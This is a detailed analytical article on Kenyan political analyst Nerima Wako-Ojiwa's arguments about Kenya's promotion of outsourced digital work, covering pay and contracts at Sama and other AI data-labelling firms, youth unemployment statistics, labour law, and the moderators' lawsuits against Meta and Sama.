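# Nerima Wako-Ojiwa on Kenya's digital-jobs policy, labour law and outsourced AI work

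## Wako-Ojiwa, Siasa Place and Kenya's plan for digital jobs

Nerima Wako-Ojiwa is a Kenyan political analyst who directs Siasa Place, an organisation that prepares young people to take part in politics. In articles and interviews in 2024 and 2025, she argued that Kenya's government promotes outsourced digital work as a remedy for youth unemployment but leaves workers without adequate legal protection. She is most concerned about data labelling and content moderation. Data labellers mark up images, video or text by hand, a task also called annotation, so that an AI system can learn from them. Content moderators review posts, images and videos to remove what a platform forbids, often violent or sexual material.

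Wako-Ojiwa, who also publishes as Nerima Wako, came to the subject from civic education. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's short biography, *Nerima Wako-Ojiwa*, dates Siasa Place to 2015 and lists her degrees in journalism and sociology and in public administration, a former column in *The East African*, and the vice-chair of a youth committee at Kenya's electoral commission. The Kenya Human Rights Commission, a non-governmental body that lists her as a member, gives her current post as executive director of Siasa Place in its profile, *Nerima Wako-Ojiwa*.

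Siasa Place bases its work on the constitutional right to public participation, and most of that work is local. According to its *About* page, it has trained more than 60 members of ward committees in advocacy, petition drafting and budget tracking, and fifteen petitions followed. It counts garbage collection in Homa Bay and renovated school toilets in Kakamega among the results. These are the organisation's own claims about its influence, and county officials might give a different account, but they show what Wako-Ojiwa means by young people's part in government, which is knowing the rules and then pressing officials to keep or change them. She has brought the same method to digital labour.

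Her views on that labour come mainly from four places. In 2024 she wrote an opinion piece for a Kenyan daily, the Nation's *Need to protect tech workers*, and an essay for the magazine Ding. The magazine was a joint venture of her organisation, the German non-profit SUPERRR Lab, and Foxglove, a British non-profit that backs legal action against technology companies. She also signed its editorial, Ding's *Big Tech's Success*, with Julia Kloiber and a former moderator, Mojez. On 24 November 2024 the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with her, which is available as a transcript, Rev's *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*, and as a written version, CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*. Much of the broadcast is narration by the correspondent, Lesley Stahl, and some lines that viewers may remember as Wako-Ojiwa's are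 Stahl's paraphrase. The longest record of her speaking freely is a June 2025 podcast from the outlet Tech Policy Press, Hendrix's *Technology, Labor Rights, and Political Power in Kenya and Across Africa* (2025), in which she appeared with the journalist Odanga Madung.

Wako-Ojiwa told Hendrix that Siasa Place works with people between 18 and 35. They now include moderators, data labellers and drivers for Uber and Bolt, and Siasa Place teaches them about their rights at work. She said young people turn to such platforms because they find so little other work.

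In the same conversation, Wako-Ojiwa said that the state pays for bots and bloggers to drown out people who share accurate information. She accused government agencies of spreading disinformation, and said the foreign ministry had twice used AI to do so. She also alleged a less visible form of censorship, in which particular accounts stop refreshing while the rest of the network runs normally, and said she is sometimes removed from X Spaces, the platform's live audio rooms, almost as soon as she joins. Her evidence for this alleged censorship is experience that she and other users compare in group chats. Deliberate throttling would explain these problems, but so would a fault at X or a bad connection, and she offered no measurements that could distinguish between them. The podcast's account of men whom the state allegedly abducted for making AI-generated pictures of the president came from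 Madung, who had interviewed some of them.

### The outsourcing chain

Technology companies seldom hire Kenyan data workers directly. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agreed to pay a California outsourcing firm called Sama $12.50 an hour per worker, according to documents that *60 Minutes* obtained. Sama hired the workers in Nairobi, where it employed more than 3,000 people, and paid them about $2 an hour, which it calls a fair wage for the region.

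One of them was Naftali Wambalo, a father of two with a degree in mathematics. He spent eight hours a day at a screen, drawing boxes around objects in photos and videos and labeling them, for example as a television or a microwave. The client company gets the labels and trains its system on them. Sama also hired for Meta, and CBS News does not say which client each of Wambalo's tasks was for, but Sama was his employer in either case.

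Kenyan policy calls this trade business process outsourcing, or BPO. It has ordinary commercial uses, since a company with a six-month labelling project may not want to open an office in Nairobi. Wako-Ojiwa objects less to the use of a middleman than to the client setting the price and the task without answering for working conditions. In the Nation she wrote that outsourcing firms help large technology companies keep workers at arm's length from their core operations and legal obligations. She pointed to 184 Facebook moderators who were then suing Meta and Sama for unfair dismissal, in a case the defendants said Kenyan courts had no power to hear.

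Some work reaches Kenya through even fewer intermediaries. Remotasks, a website run by the American company Scale AI, let people sign up, pick tasks and collect a fee for each. In March 2024, as workers began to complain publicly about missing payments, it shut down in Kenya and locked them out of their accounts. Scale AI told *60 Minutes* that it had paid for all work done within its guidelines.

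### Why the government wants digital jobs

Kenya needs many new jobs quickly. Ngaira, Ndanu and Magero (2026), in *Policy dialogue calls for a new approach to youth employment in Kenya*, estimate that between 800,000 and one million young people enter the labour market every year. The formal economy created 78,600 jobs in 2024, or one for every ten to thirteen new entrants, not counting people already out of work.

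President William Ruto campaigned on jobs, according to The Standard's *While Ruto stutters, unemployment threatens to fuel a youth revolution*. Wako-Ojiwa told *60 Minutes* that Ruto has to create at least a million jobs a year, which she called "a very tight position to be in". But she faults officials for counting opportunities without asking "are they good opportunities".

Digital work appeals to a government in this position because the customers are abroad and pay in dollars, and the country has graduates who can do the work. Kenya also promotes itself as a technology centre, the "Silicon Savannah". CBS News' *How Kenya became the "Silicon Savannah"* traces the nickname to M-Pesa, the mobile-money service that the phone company Safaricom launched in 2007. More recently, Microsoft and G42, an AI firm from the United Arab Emirates, pledged $1 billion towards Kenya's digital economy.

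The nickname, though, covers both Kenyan products such as M-Pesa, which made money for a Kenyan company, and services such as image labelling for a Californian client, which the client can buy in several other countries. Meg Whitman, a former head of eBay and Hewlett-Packard who was then the American ambassador, listed software engineering and business process outsourcing together among the technology jobs coming to Kenya. Wako-Ojiwa's criticism applies to the outsourcing. Whitman, who wanted more American investment in Kenya, agreed with part of that criticism, saying in the same interview that the country needed to update its labour laws.

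Ruto has offered financial incentives to attract the companies, according to CBS News. Kenyan tax law already included some. A firm licensed to operate in an export processing zone (EPZ), an area reserved for businesses that sell abroad, pays no corporate income tax for its first ten years. The legal name of Sama's Kenyan subsidiary is Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited. Individuals who earn a living online have fared differently. Wako-Ojiwa complains in her Ding essay of an "adversarial taxation regime" that confused a once thriving community of young Kenyans making videos for TikTok and YouTube.

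The state supports workers mainly through Ajira and Jitume, two programmes that train young people for online work. Wako-Ojiwa's essay draws on a rapid study by Siasa Place of urban youth in Nairobi, Mombasa, Kisumu and Nakuru. About 54% of respondents approved of such programmes, but only 15% thought there was enough information about what digital jobs involve and what training exists. While 92% agreed that digitalisation had created more opportunities for work, only 39% had looked into a digital job.

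The essay gives no sample size, so these percentages are best taken as rough, and they measure opinion. A programme can be popular and train large numbers of people without placing many of them in work. The most important results here would be how many trainees found paid tasks, for how long and at what rate. Wako-Ojiwa's recommendations address this gap by asking the government to add to Ajira and Jitume rather than scrap them. She wants support to continue after the training ends, including access to equipment and capital, and programmes that outlast a change of government.

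Ruto visited a village called Taptengelei and promised its young people computers so that they could earn dollars working for organisations in the United States and elsewhere. A humorous video of the visit spread and fixed the policy in the public mind, and "Taptengelei" became shorthand for getting rich in a village by working online. Wako-Ojiwa uses the word with some bitterness. She wrote that the politicians who urge young people to join in have often said nothing about the risks.

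Madung put the political point more harshly. He told Hendrix that the digital jobs the president promises are the same ones that Wako-Ojiwa and the workers' movement are fighting to make more dignified, and that the promise assumes Kenya belongs at the bottom of the AI food chain. Wako-Ojiwa said he had responded very well, but the claim is his. She is more open to the jobs themselves, provided that they become decent work, with fair pay, security and respect for workers' rights.

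### The 67% figure

In the 2025 podcast, Wako-Ojiwa said that Kenya "is 68% unemployed". This is far too high. The Kenya National Bureau of Statistics' *Quarterly Labour Force Report* (2023) put the unemployment rate at 4.9% in the last three months of 2022 and found that 63.4% of people aged 15 to 64 had work.

She was probably repeating the 67% youth unemployment rate that circulates widely in Kenya and that *60 Minutes* had also used, though her figure was one point higher and she left out the word "youth". The 67% figure is no more accurate. In the bureau's counts for late 2022, half of Kenyans aged 15 to 34 had work, so the rate would be 50% even if every student and full-time parent in that age group counted as unemployed.

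Journalists usually credit the 67% figure to the Federation of Kenya Employers, whose website puts unemployment at 67% for ages 15 to 34 and 12.7% for the country as a whole, without giving a date or source. *Kenya Country Report for the 2014 Ministerial Conference on Youth Employment* (Kaane, 2014), written for a meeting of African ministers, opens with an almost identical sentence that predates the figure's current fame. Later, the same report makes a different claim, that about 67% of Kenya's *unemployed* are between 15 and 34.

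Saying that 67% of unemployed people are young is different from saying that 67% of young people are unemployed. Only the first claim fits the rest of Kaane's report, which puts the highest unemployment rate at any age at 35%, for people around 20, and includes a table counting 1.74 million unemployed among 15.2 million young people. A World Bank blog post on a 2005 household survey likewise says that seven in ten unemployed Kenyans were aged 18 to 35. The companion figure of 12.7% dates from 2005/06, so it was already old in 2014.

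Most likely, then, somebody writing a summary reported a share as a rate, and others copied it. The fact-checking organisation Africa Check instead attributed the 67% to an International Labour Organization (ILO) estimate for 2014, in an article rejecting a trade unionist's claim that 70% of Kenyans were unemployed. But that is hard to reconcile with the youth unemployment rate of 17.6% for 2015 given in the same article, which the United Nations Development Programme derived from the ILO's own models.

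Better figures exist, but they differ, mostly because they count different people. The bureau's strict definition covers only those who have no work, have looked for it in the past four weeks and are available to start. Its broader measure adds people who want work but have stopped looking, or who are looking but cannot start yet. FRED's *Youth Unemployment Rate for Kenya* reproduces a World Bank series that stops at age 24. Afrobarometer's *Dissatisfaction and disengagement mark young Kenyans' outlook* (2023) uses a different question, whether respondents have a job that pays a cash income.

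| Measure | Ages | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict unemployment rate, from the bureau's counts | 15–34 | Late 2022 | 8.1% |
| Broader unemployment rate, from the bureau's counts | 15–34 | Late 2022 | 20.1% |
| Not in employment, education or training (bureau) | 15–34 | Late 2022 | 19.0% |
| World Bank series | 15–24 | 2025 | 15.2% |
| No cash job and looking for one (Afrobarometer) | 18–35 | 2021 | 41% |

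The last row suggests the most charitable reading of Wako-Ojiwa's remark. Afrobarometer found that 41% of young Kenyans had no job and were looking for one, and another 24% had no job and were not looking. In total, 65% had no job that paid cash, which is close to her 68%. But students account for 18 of those 65 points, and anyone working unpaid on the family farm would also count as jobless. It would have been fair to say that two thirds of young Kenyans had no paid job in 2021, students included, but not that 68% were unemployed.

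The error hurts her case less than one might expect, because very few Kenyans can afford to be unemployed in the statistician's sense. An official of the statistics bureau told Africa Check that people without proper jobs do something, "like hawking", and so are not counted as unemployed. Citizen Digital's *About 1 million youth enter labour market yearly* (2026) reports a 2026 study which found that more than 80% of young people who get work end up in informal jobs, with no written contract and no social security contributions. Someone choosing between street trading and labelling images for $2 an hour has the weak bargaining position that Wako-Ojiwa describes, even though official figures don't count that person as unemployed. Her argument depends on a shortage of good jobs, for which the evidence is strong, and does not require two thirds of the country to be idle.

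Sara Elder of the ILO said in the Kenya News Agency's *ILO calls for stronger policies to tackle youth unemployment crisis* (2026) that the ILO does not receive regular labour force statistics from Kenya and so finds it hard to comment on the country. The bureau has begun a nationwide household survey, the *2026 Kenya Integrated Labour Force Survey (ILFS)*, which will also measure employment on digital platforms.

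## Her argument that the government counts jobs and neglects their quality

Wako-Ojiwa has not set out this argument in one place, but it can be pieced together from her articles and interviews. The government needs many jobs quickly, so it promotes digital work without asking much about the terms. Young people with few alternatives accept those terms, so employers have little reason to improve them. A rising number of digital jobs therefore does not show that young Kenyans are better off.

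Newsline's *Siasa Place launched a study Taptangelei advocating for youth employment* covered the launch of Siasa Place's 2024 study of young people and digital work. At the launch, Wako-Ojiwa said the government had turned to online jobs partly because it could not "demonstrate tangible job creation".

She judges jobs by whether they are decent work, and in Ding she asks for fair pay, security, and room for growth and fulfilment. Fulfilment is hard to measure, but outsiders can check pay and security, and researchers have done so, particularly at Sama.

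National figures support her general point that counting jobs does not show their quality. In *Kenya gig economy grows as youth turn to digital jobs*, Etyang (2026) reports an Ipsos estimate that Kenya gained 782,300 jobs in 2024. That is almost enough for the people who enter the labour market each year, but about nine in ten of the jobs were informal.

It is harder to establish that officials promote any digital job, whatever its terms. Ruto has promised a million jobs through IT-enabled services, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford and the Berlin Social Science Centre that scores companies on working conditions. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports at least 12 publicly documented dealings between Kenya and global technology companies since 2023. The agreements behind many of them remain largely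 hidden, so the public cannot check whether officials asked for labour standards in return. In the government's favour, KEPSA's *Ajira Digital launches a report on emerging trends and private sector opportunities* (2025) describes a national study of how ready young people are for "high value" work. Officials evidently care what kind of work people find, but well-paid work can still come on a one-month contract.

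### What young people told Siasa Place

Neither Wako-Ojiwa's essay nor the press coverage gives the study's sample size or explains how Siasa Place chose its respondents in the four cities. Several results favour the government. Most respondents saw new opportunities in digitalisation and approved of the state's training programmes, and 35% liked the government's efforts to popularise digital jobs, according to The Kenya Times' *Report reveals how Gen Z reacted to Ruto's finya computer jobs*. The most common complaint, that digital jobs offer very limited opportunities, came from only 25.5%. Another 22% thought the training was insufficient.

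Two figures in Wako-Ojiwa's summary probably make the government look worse than the survey answers justify. She wrote that 29% of respondents believed digital jobs neither solve unemployment nor come with adequate information. The Kenya Times lists these as separate complaints, at 14% and 16%, which suggests that someone added them together. She also wrote that only 15% found the information adequate, but if the other 85% had found it inadequate, far more than 16% should have complained about it. Most likely, respondents were naming things they liked and disliked about the government's campaign, and most did not mention information at all.

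The study also provides little information about data labelling. Only 39% of respondents had explored digital jobs, and Wako-Ojiwa said at the launch that many of them described research and online writing rather than the coding Siasa Place had expected. *Kenyan digital workers subjected to mundane jobs, poor pay* (Mbogoh, 2024) quotes her as adding that they earn less than they would in the United States or Britain.

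Respondents drew a distinction that is more useful to her argument. They used "work" for something that brings in money for a while and "employment" for something regular and predictable. Most saw online jobs as work, a "landing space" while they waited for a real job. Someone who wants a stopgap may not mind a short contract, but a government that presents such jobs as its answer to unemployment is counting jobs that these young people would not call employment.

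### Pay

Wako-Ojiwa told *60 Minutes* that the work pays about $1.50 to $2 an hour. The lowest pay at Sama's Kenyan offices is below that range. Since August 2025 it has been 30,805 shillings (about $238) a month, which is about $1.20 an hour for a 45-hour week or $1.40 for a 40-hour week.

The $12.50 an hour that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama was six to nine times what workers on the project took home, according to a passage from *TIME* magazine in Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*. But the $12.50 also had to cover managers, offices, equipment and counselling, and without a breakdown nobody can tell how much was profit. Business Today puts OpenAI's three contracts at about $200,000 in total, which at that rate buys 16,000 hours, or roughly eight people's work for a year, from a firm with more than 3,000 workers. The margin on this work may therefore not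 be typical of Sama's other contracts. Still, OpenAI's price seems to have left some room for higher wages on this project.

Sama's reply that it pays a fair wage for the region is true by one measure. Fairwork confirmed that the company pays its workers more than the legal minimum, and on time. For *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023), Muldoon, Cant and colleagues interviewed 46 workers and managers at three of Sama's East African sites that year. One senior manager put wages 10–15% above the going rate for outsourcing, and workers who had been at other firms called Sama one of the better employers.

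Sama set itself a higher standard, though, by advertising that it pays a living wage. Its staff calculated a living wage for Kenya, and Muldoon and colleagues saw a payslip below that figure. A senior manager told them that the figure was a benchmark, which Sama met once bonuses and benefits were included. Sama has since raised its lowest salary above the old benchmark, but Fairwork objects that the calculation leaves out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants. The pay is therefore fair compared with other outsourcing firms' pay, but too low if a wage is supposed to support a family.

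There is less evidence about workers outside Sama. The wage-data organisation WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, ran a survey that received 57 responses, which WageIndicator reported in *Life After Meta* (2026). Most respondents earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men, and no women, earned what WageIndicator calls a living tariff, which includes costs that self-employed people bear themselves, such as internet access and electricity.

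| Monthly pay or benchmark in Kenya | Date | Shillings |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pay at Sama, by one worker's account (Muldoon and colleagues) | 2023 | 20,000 |
| Base pay on one Sama payslip (Muldoon and colleagues) | 2023 | 23,805 |
| Living wage as Sama calculated it (Muldoon and colleagues) | 2022 | 27,469 |
| Lowest salary at Sama (Fairwork) | From August 2025 | 30,805 |
| Average for women, main employer or platform only (WageIndicator) | 2026 | 21,850 |
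| Average for men, main employer or platform only (WageIndicator) | 2026 | 26,107 |

These benchmarks are more informative than the comparison with rich countries common in the Kenyan press. For example, The Star's *Digital jobs in Kenya pay less due to lack of structures* (2025) reports that Kenyans earn up to five times less than people doing similar digital work elsewhere. Prices and pay for almost every job differ between countries, so a gap of that size does not by itself mean that a job fails to be decent work.

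### Contracts and the unpaid "bench"

Wako-Ojiwa also said she had seen contracts lasting a month, a week or a few days. This matches what Muldoon and colleagues heard at Sama in 2023. Senior managers told them that most employees might be on yearly contracts, but most workers reported contracts of one or three months, and some reported contracts of only a week. One person they interviewed on a Friday had no contract for the following week.

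Sama's practice has improved since then. By 2025, new workers started on a training contract of up to ten days, then moved to one that lasted as long as their project. But Fairwork found that even people who had worked there for several years could not get a permanent contract.

Workers on short contracts may still stay for years. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) gives an average stay of 25 months for entry-level staff in 2020, and managers later told Muldoon and colleagues that people often stayed for more than five years. But a short contract lets the firm stop paying when a client's work dries up. The worker then goes "on the bench", waiting without wages for another project. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a former moderator at an American outsourcing firm said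 she had spent months at a time on the bench and struggled to pay for rent and food. The risk of losing a client thus falls largely on the workers, who are least able to bear it, and Sama pays no severance when it lets a fixed-term contract lapse.

Fear of being replaced also weakens workers' bargaining position, as Wako-Ojiwa's argument predicts. An image annotator whom Fairwork calls Faith said managers remind staff that many people are willing to take their jobs. Wako-Ojiwa went further on *60 Minutes*, saying that companies "could pay whatever and have whatever working conditions" and still fill their vacancies. That is too strong, since Sama pays more than the legal minimum. Sama also made or promised 22 changes during Fairwork's latest assessment, including pay for compulsory meetings and for time spent correcting earlier tasks. Outside pressure can evidently improve terms even when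 many people want the jobs.

Fairwork's overall score for Sama fell from 5 out of 10 in 2023 to 3 in 2025. This does not mean conditions got worse, because Fairwork gave credit for promises in 2023 but counted only what Sama had put into practice in 2025. It could not confirm seven of the company's 24 earlier commitments. Sama kept its points for the minimum wage, safe conditions and basic contract terms, and received none for management or worker representation.

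Sama did not let Fairwork visit its sites or survey all its staff this time, so the researchers interviewed 32 workers they found through unions, other organisations and social media. People with grievances may have been more likely to come forward. In 2023 Sama arranged most of the interviews, which probably biased them in its favour. Workers described insecure contracts and a fear of complaining both times, which makes those findings more credible than if they had come from only one set of interviews.

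### Psychological harm

Workers gave the testimony about psychological harm on *60 Minutes*. Wambalo, the mathematics graduate, also had to sift through pornography and extreme violence, and said the work had damaged his marriage. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan expected a translation job but had to look at dismembered bodies. She told CBS News that she now finds it "easier to cry than to speak". A moderator from Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, told AlgorithmWatch that he had to review footage of the war there. Much of the footage was ambiguous, which lowered his accuracy score and cut his bonus.

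It is much less clear how common such harm is. Chukunzira's *Digital chains, mental strains* reports anxiety, burnout and trauma, based on interviews with moderators and data labellers in Nairobi. But she is a researcher at Siasa Place, and her summary gives no numbers. In WageIndicator's survey, six in ten respondents called their work mentally exhausting and nine in ten were worried about the future. But they answered during mass layoffs, and exhaustion is not the same as trauma.

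Workers called the counselling badly inadequate, while Sama told *60 Minutes* that "fully licensed professionals" had provided it. Both could be true, since a licensed counsellor may have too little time or no training in trauma. Meta and OpenAI said they were committed to safe conditions and access to counselling. According to Business Today, OpenAI had earlier told *TIME* that Sama managed pay and mental health support and that workers could refuse assignments without penalty. A right to refuse gives less protection to workers whose contracts are about to expire. OpenAI's reply also illustrates Wako-Ojiwa's complaint about middlemen, because it leaves responsibility for the conditions with the outsourcing firm.

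Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023, more than a year before the broadcast, so the most disturbing testimony from its former workers describes work the company no longer does. Drawing boxes around cars can be stressful when software times the work, but it does not require workers to watch footage of killings.

### Evidence that the jobs raise incomes

The best evidence for the government's side is a randomised trial that Atkin and colleagues ran in partnership with Sama. Starting in 2017, they randomly divided 1,115 low-income applicants to the company's ten-day training course into three groups. They offered 286 people the training, 548 the training plus a referral for a job at Sama, and 281 neither. About two and a half years later, those with a referral earned 37% more than those offered neither, and their unemployment rate was ten percentage points lower. The earnings gain was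 60% for women and 26% for men. Only about half of the people with a referral ever worked at Sama, so the benefit to those it hired was probably larger.

In J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, people who got neither training nor a referral earned an average of 13,440 shillings a month and worked 27.7 hours a week. A referral added 5.7 hours. On those averages, income per hour rose by only about 14%, so more than half of the gain in income came from more hours of paid work. People with a referral also saved more and were more satisfied with their lives. Sama told Innovations for Poverty Action that, for most trainees, its training led to their first formal job.

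These results are evidence against any suggestion that the jobs leave people no better off. However, the trial covered image tagging and similar work, not moderation, at one firm that pays better than most. It compared a job at Sama with what applicants would otherwise have had, which was often no job at all. A job can be better than that and still fall short of what Wako-Ojiwa thinks a job ought to provide, so the results do not conflict with her demand for decent work.

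After 16 months, the people who received only training earned less than those who had received nothing, apparently because some were holding out for digital work that did not come. The men later caught up, but the women were still behind at the end of the study. Ajira and Jitume also offer training, so this result supports Wako-Ojiwa's request for help after the course ends.

### "Modern day slavery" and "sweatshops"

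Wako-Ojiwa's most quoted remark, given in her own words in the Rev transcript, is that the work is "like modern day slavery because it's cheap labor". In the narration, Stahl attributes to her the comparison with sweatshops, "with computers instead of sewing machines".

The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention defines forced labour as work that people do under threat of a penalty and have not offered to do voluntarily. Sama's labour is cheap, but it does not fit this definition. The workers applied for their jobs and can leave them, and they are afraid of being dismissed. Faith said that those who bring up pay or hours are told they can quit.

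Some of the workers' allegations come closer to the definition. Berhane Gebrekidan said her employer had misled her about the job, and some workers told Fairwork they felt pressured to work unpaid overtime under threat of dismissal. Remotasks workers said the platform closed accounts just before payday. The ILO treats deception, threats and withheld wages as warning signs of forced labour, though each would need to be proved in the particular case. Its list of signs does not include low pay, the reason Wako-Ojiwa gave.

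Forced labour can be defined more broadly. In *Digital Shadows*, an opinion article published by United Nations University in June 2025, the university heads Mpedi and Marwala argue that coercion in digital work is more often economic than physical. Poverty does leave people with little real choice, but if that were enough to make labour forced, the term would also cover street hawkers and most casual labourers, and would no longer single out employers who deceive or threaten their staff.

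"Slavery" conveys how unequal the bargain is, but it is easy to reply that anyone may resign. "Sweatshop" is more accurate, because people usually take sweatshop jobs over something worse, and the jobs can still be bad. In 2023, workers at Sama described ten-hour days with an hour of breaks, and unpaid Saturday shifts for those who had missed their targets. But "sweatshop" is too harsh for some of the jobs Sama offered by 2025, when workers on fixed-term contracts had paid leave and private health insurance, though those on casual contracts had neither.

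## Whether Kenyan labour law protects data workers and moderators

When Lesley Stahl asked on *60 Minutes* whether Kenya had no labour laws, Wako-Ojiwa replied more narrowly: "Our labor law is about 20-years-old," according to Rev's transcript. "It doesn't touch on digital labor." Stahl herself had called the laws "lax" earlier in the broadcast.

She most likely meant the Employment Act, Kenya's main statute on individual employment, which she named when she made the same complaint to Hendrix the following June. Parliament passed it in 2007, so it was 17 years old when the programme aired. "About 20" is a fair approximation, but the "more than 20 years" she gave Hendrix is too high. She is right that the Act has no provisions on online platforms, data labelling or content moderation. But it still covers employees in industries it has no provisions on, such as flower farms and call centres.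 How far it protects data workers depends on whether they are employees and, if so, which company employs them.

### Whom the Employment Act covers

Kenya's Employment Act defines an employee as a person "employed for wages or a salary", and an employer as a person or company that has entered into a written, oral or implied contract of service with someone. Employees are entitled to 21 working days of paid leave a year, paid sick leave, a weekly rest day and protection from unfair dismissal. Those made redundant get at least 15 days' pay for each full year worked. Separate wage orders set minimum pay. Self-employed people have none of these rights.

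The Employment Act clearly covers employees of outsourcing firms, and Sama treats its staff as covered. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that the company issued redundancy notices under section 40 in April 2026, after losing a Meta contract.

The Act does much less for people on very short contracts. Sick pay starts only after two consecutive months of service, and someone who leaves before then has earned no paid annual leave. A contract for less than three months does not have to be in writing. The Act also sets no limit on how often a firm may renew a fixed-term contract, and Kenyan courts generally hold that a worker has no right to renewal. A firm that hires by the month can therefore obey the law and still offer almost no security. This gap affects shop assistants as much as image annotators, so a clause recognising digital work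 would not close it.

Someone who labels images for a fee per task on a site such as Remotasks is in a weaker position. The Act covers piece work, where pay depends on output, but a contract of service is hard to prove. Platforms usually classify their users as independent contractors, and a worker who disagreed would have to persuade a court that the platform controlled the work as an employer does. Few people would go to court over a few weeks' fees. The Remotasks users who told *60 Minutes* about closed accounts and missing pay said they had no way even to complain.

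*AI and the African Gig Economy*, from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, argues that annotators miss out on the minimum wage and paid leave because they are independent contractors. That fits Remotasks, but the same list of firms includes Sama, whose annotators are employees. The paper's comparison with Europe is more useful. A 2024 European Union directive requires platforms to explain account suspensions and to have a person oversee such decisions. A similar rule in Kenya could have helped the Remotasks users even if they had remained self-employed.

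An employee who wants to hold the client company liable also faces the problem that their contract is with the outsourcing firm. The Act's definition of an employer includes the "agent, foreman, manager or factor" of whoever made the contract. Meta could be the employer if Sama was only its agent, but both companies maintain that Sama was an independent business selling a service, which would make Meta its customer.

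### The reforms she asks for

In the Nation, Wako-Ojiwa asked for employment laws that recognise digital work as legitimate employment, set minimum pay and contractual obligations, and require firms to provide healthcare. Siasa Place's *Why Digital Labour Must Be Recognised as Real Work* also calls for pension contributions and the right to unionise. Most of these proposals would make more difference to people paid per task than to employees.

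| Proposal | Employee of an outsourcing firm | Self-employed worker paid per task |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition as employment | Already recognised | Only if a court finds a contract of service |
| Minimum pay | Minimum wage applies | None |
| Contract terms | Written terms, including a job description, from three months | Whatever the platform sets |
| Healthcare from the firm | Medicine during illness, but no specific duty to provide psychological care | None |

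The changes she lists in the Nation do not include a rule making the client company jointly liable for working conditions, which would best address her complaint about middlemen. Without such a rule, a moderator could be fully recognised as an employee and still have a claim only against the outsourcing firm.

In its own study, Siasa Place credits Kenya with "progressive labour protections", which seems to contradict what its director said on television. The two can be reconciled because the Act protects people in steady employment fairly well. For self-employed platform workers, the problem is mainly the statute. For employees of outsourcing firms, it is partly the weak rules on short contracts and partly enforcement, since workers already have rights to a proper contract and fair redundancy but have struggled to use them.

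Judges can also fill some gaps without new legislation. In June 2026 a court held that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace, Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. The ruling meets part of Siasa Place's demand, although the right to benefit from collective agreements helps workers little where no union has yet negotiated one.

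### The cases against Meta and Sama

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, he alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. Meta asked the Employment and Labour Relations Court to dismiss the claim against it, arguing that it was a foreign company that did no business in Kenya. In February 2023 the judge refused and allowed Motaung to seek permission to serve the papers abroad.

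By then Sama had announced that it was leaving content moderation and making its moderators redundant. In March 2023, 43 of them sued Sama, Meta and Majorel, the outsourcing firm taking over the work. Others joined later, making 184 in total, the number Wako-Ojiwa mentions, or 183 by some counts. The moderators called the redundancy a sham. According to The EastAfrican's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over layoffs by contractor* (2024), they said Sama had dismissed them for organising a union and that they were then blacklisted at Majorel. They asked for reinstatement, compensation and a declaration that their non-disclosure agreements were invalid.

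Meta again argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, and lost in April 2023. On 2 June, in the same case, Justice Byram Ongaya found that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and Sama its agent. Kenya's Court of Appeal's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024) reproduces his reasoning. Meta owned the work and the software used to do it, set the policies, measured performance digitally and used the results to calculate pay. Sama recruited and trained the moderators and provided their workspace. Ongaya noted that nobody had shown him the contract between Meta and Sama, so his finding relied partly on the absence of evidence that Meta might produce at trial.

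He ordered Meta and the outsourcing firms to keep the moderators' contracts in force until the case ended, and to replace "wellness counselling" with proper medical and psychiatric care. He also told several bodies that had joined the case to review whether the law adequately protected digital workers and report back, which is close to what Wako-Ojiwa wants from the government.

The orders achieved little. Mediation under former chief justice Willy Mutunga failed later that year, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of buying time. In December 2023 another judge declined to hold Meta in contempt for not complying with the orders. Foxglove, which was supporting the moderators, still called the June ruling the most important they had won, according to *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023), a Reuters report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star.

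The moderators lost it nine months later. On 20 September 2024 the same three appeal judges gave two judgments, one in the moderators' favour and one against them.

The moderators won on jurisdiction. Meta's lawyer had argued that the company had neither a real nor a virtual presence in Kenya and had never been party to the moderators' contracts. Mutemi replied that Facebook had millions of users there, earned money from them and paid Kenya's digital service tax. Kenya's Court of Appeal held in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024) that a court must hear evidence before deciding whether Meta operates in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators, because these are questions of fact. It dismissed Meta's appeals and let both cases continue.

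In the second judgment, the appeal judges set aside Ongaya's entire ruling. They found that he had wrongly decided disputed facts and granted what amounted to final orders before a trial. They noted, for example, the companies' claim that the moderators had produced only one medical report, which described insomnia. Their judgment overturned his orders on contracts and psychiatric care and his finding that Meta was the principal employer. Muthoni's *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (2024) described the result accurately, but many other accounts mention only the moderators' win. Nothias's 2026 chronology still reports the ruling that Meta was the "true employer" but not that the appeal judges overturned it.

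They left open whether Meta was the employer, and the answer may also decide whether the redundancy was lawful. Sama says it had stopped moderating content, so every moderator's post had disappeared. But Meta's moderation work had moved to Majorel. Techweez's *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant* (2026) reports that in June 2026, in an apparently separate case, the employment court ruled that employers must prove a job has truly become unnecessary. Sama could probably pass that test if it was the only employer, but Meta would find it much harder.

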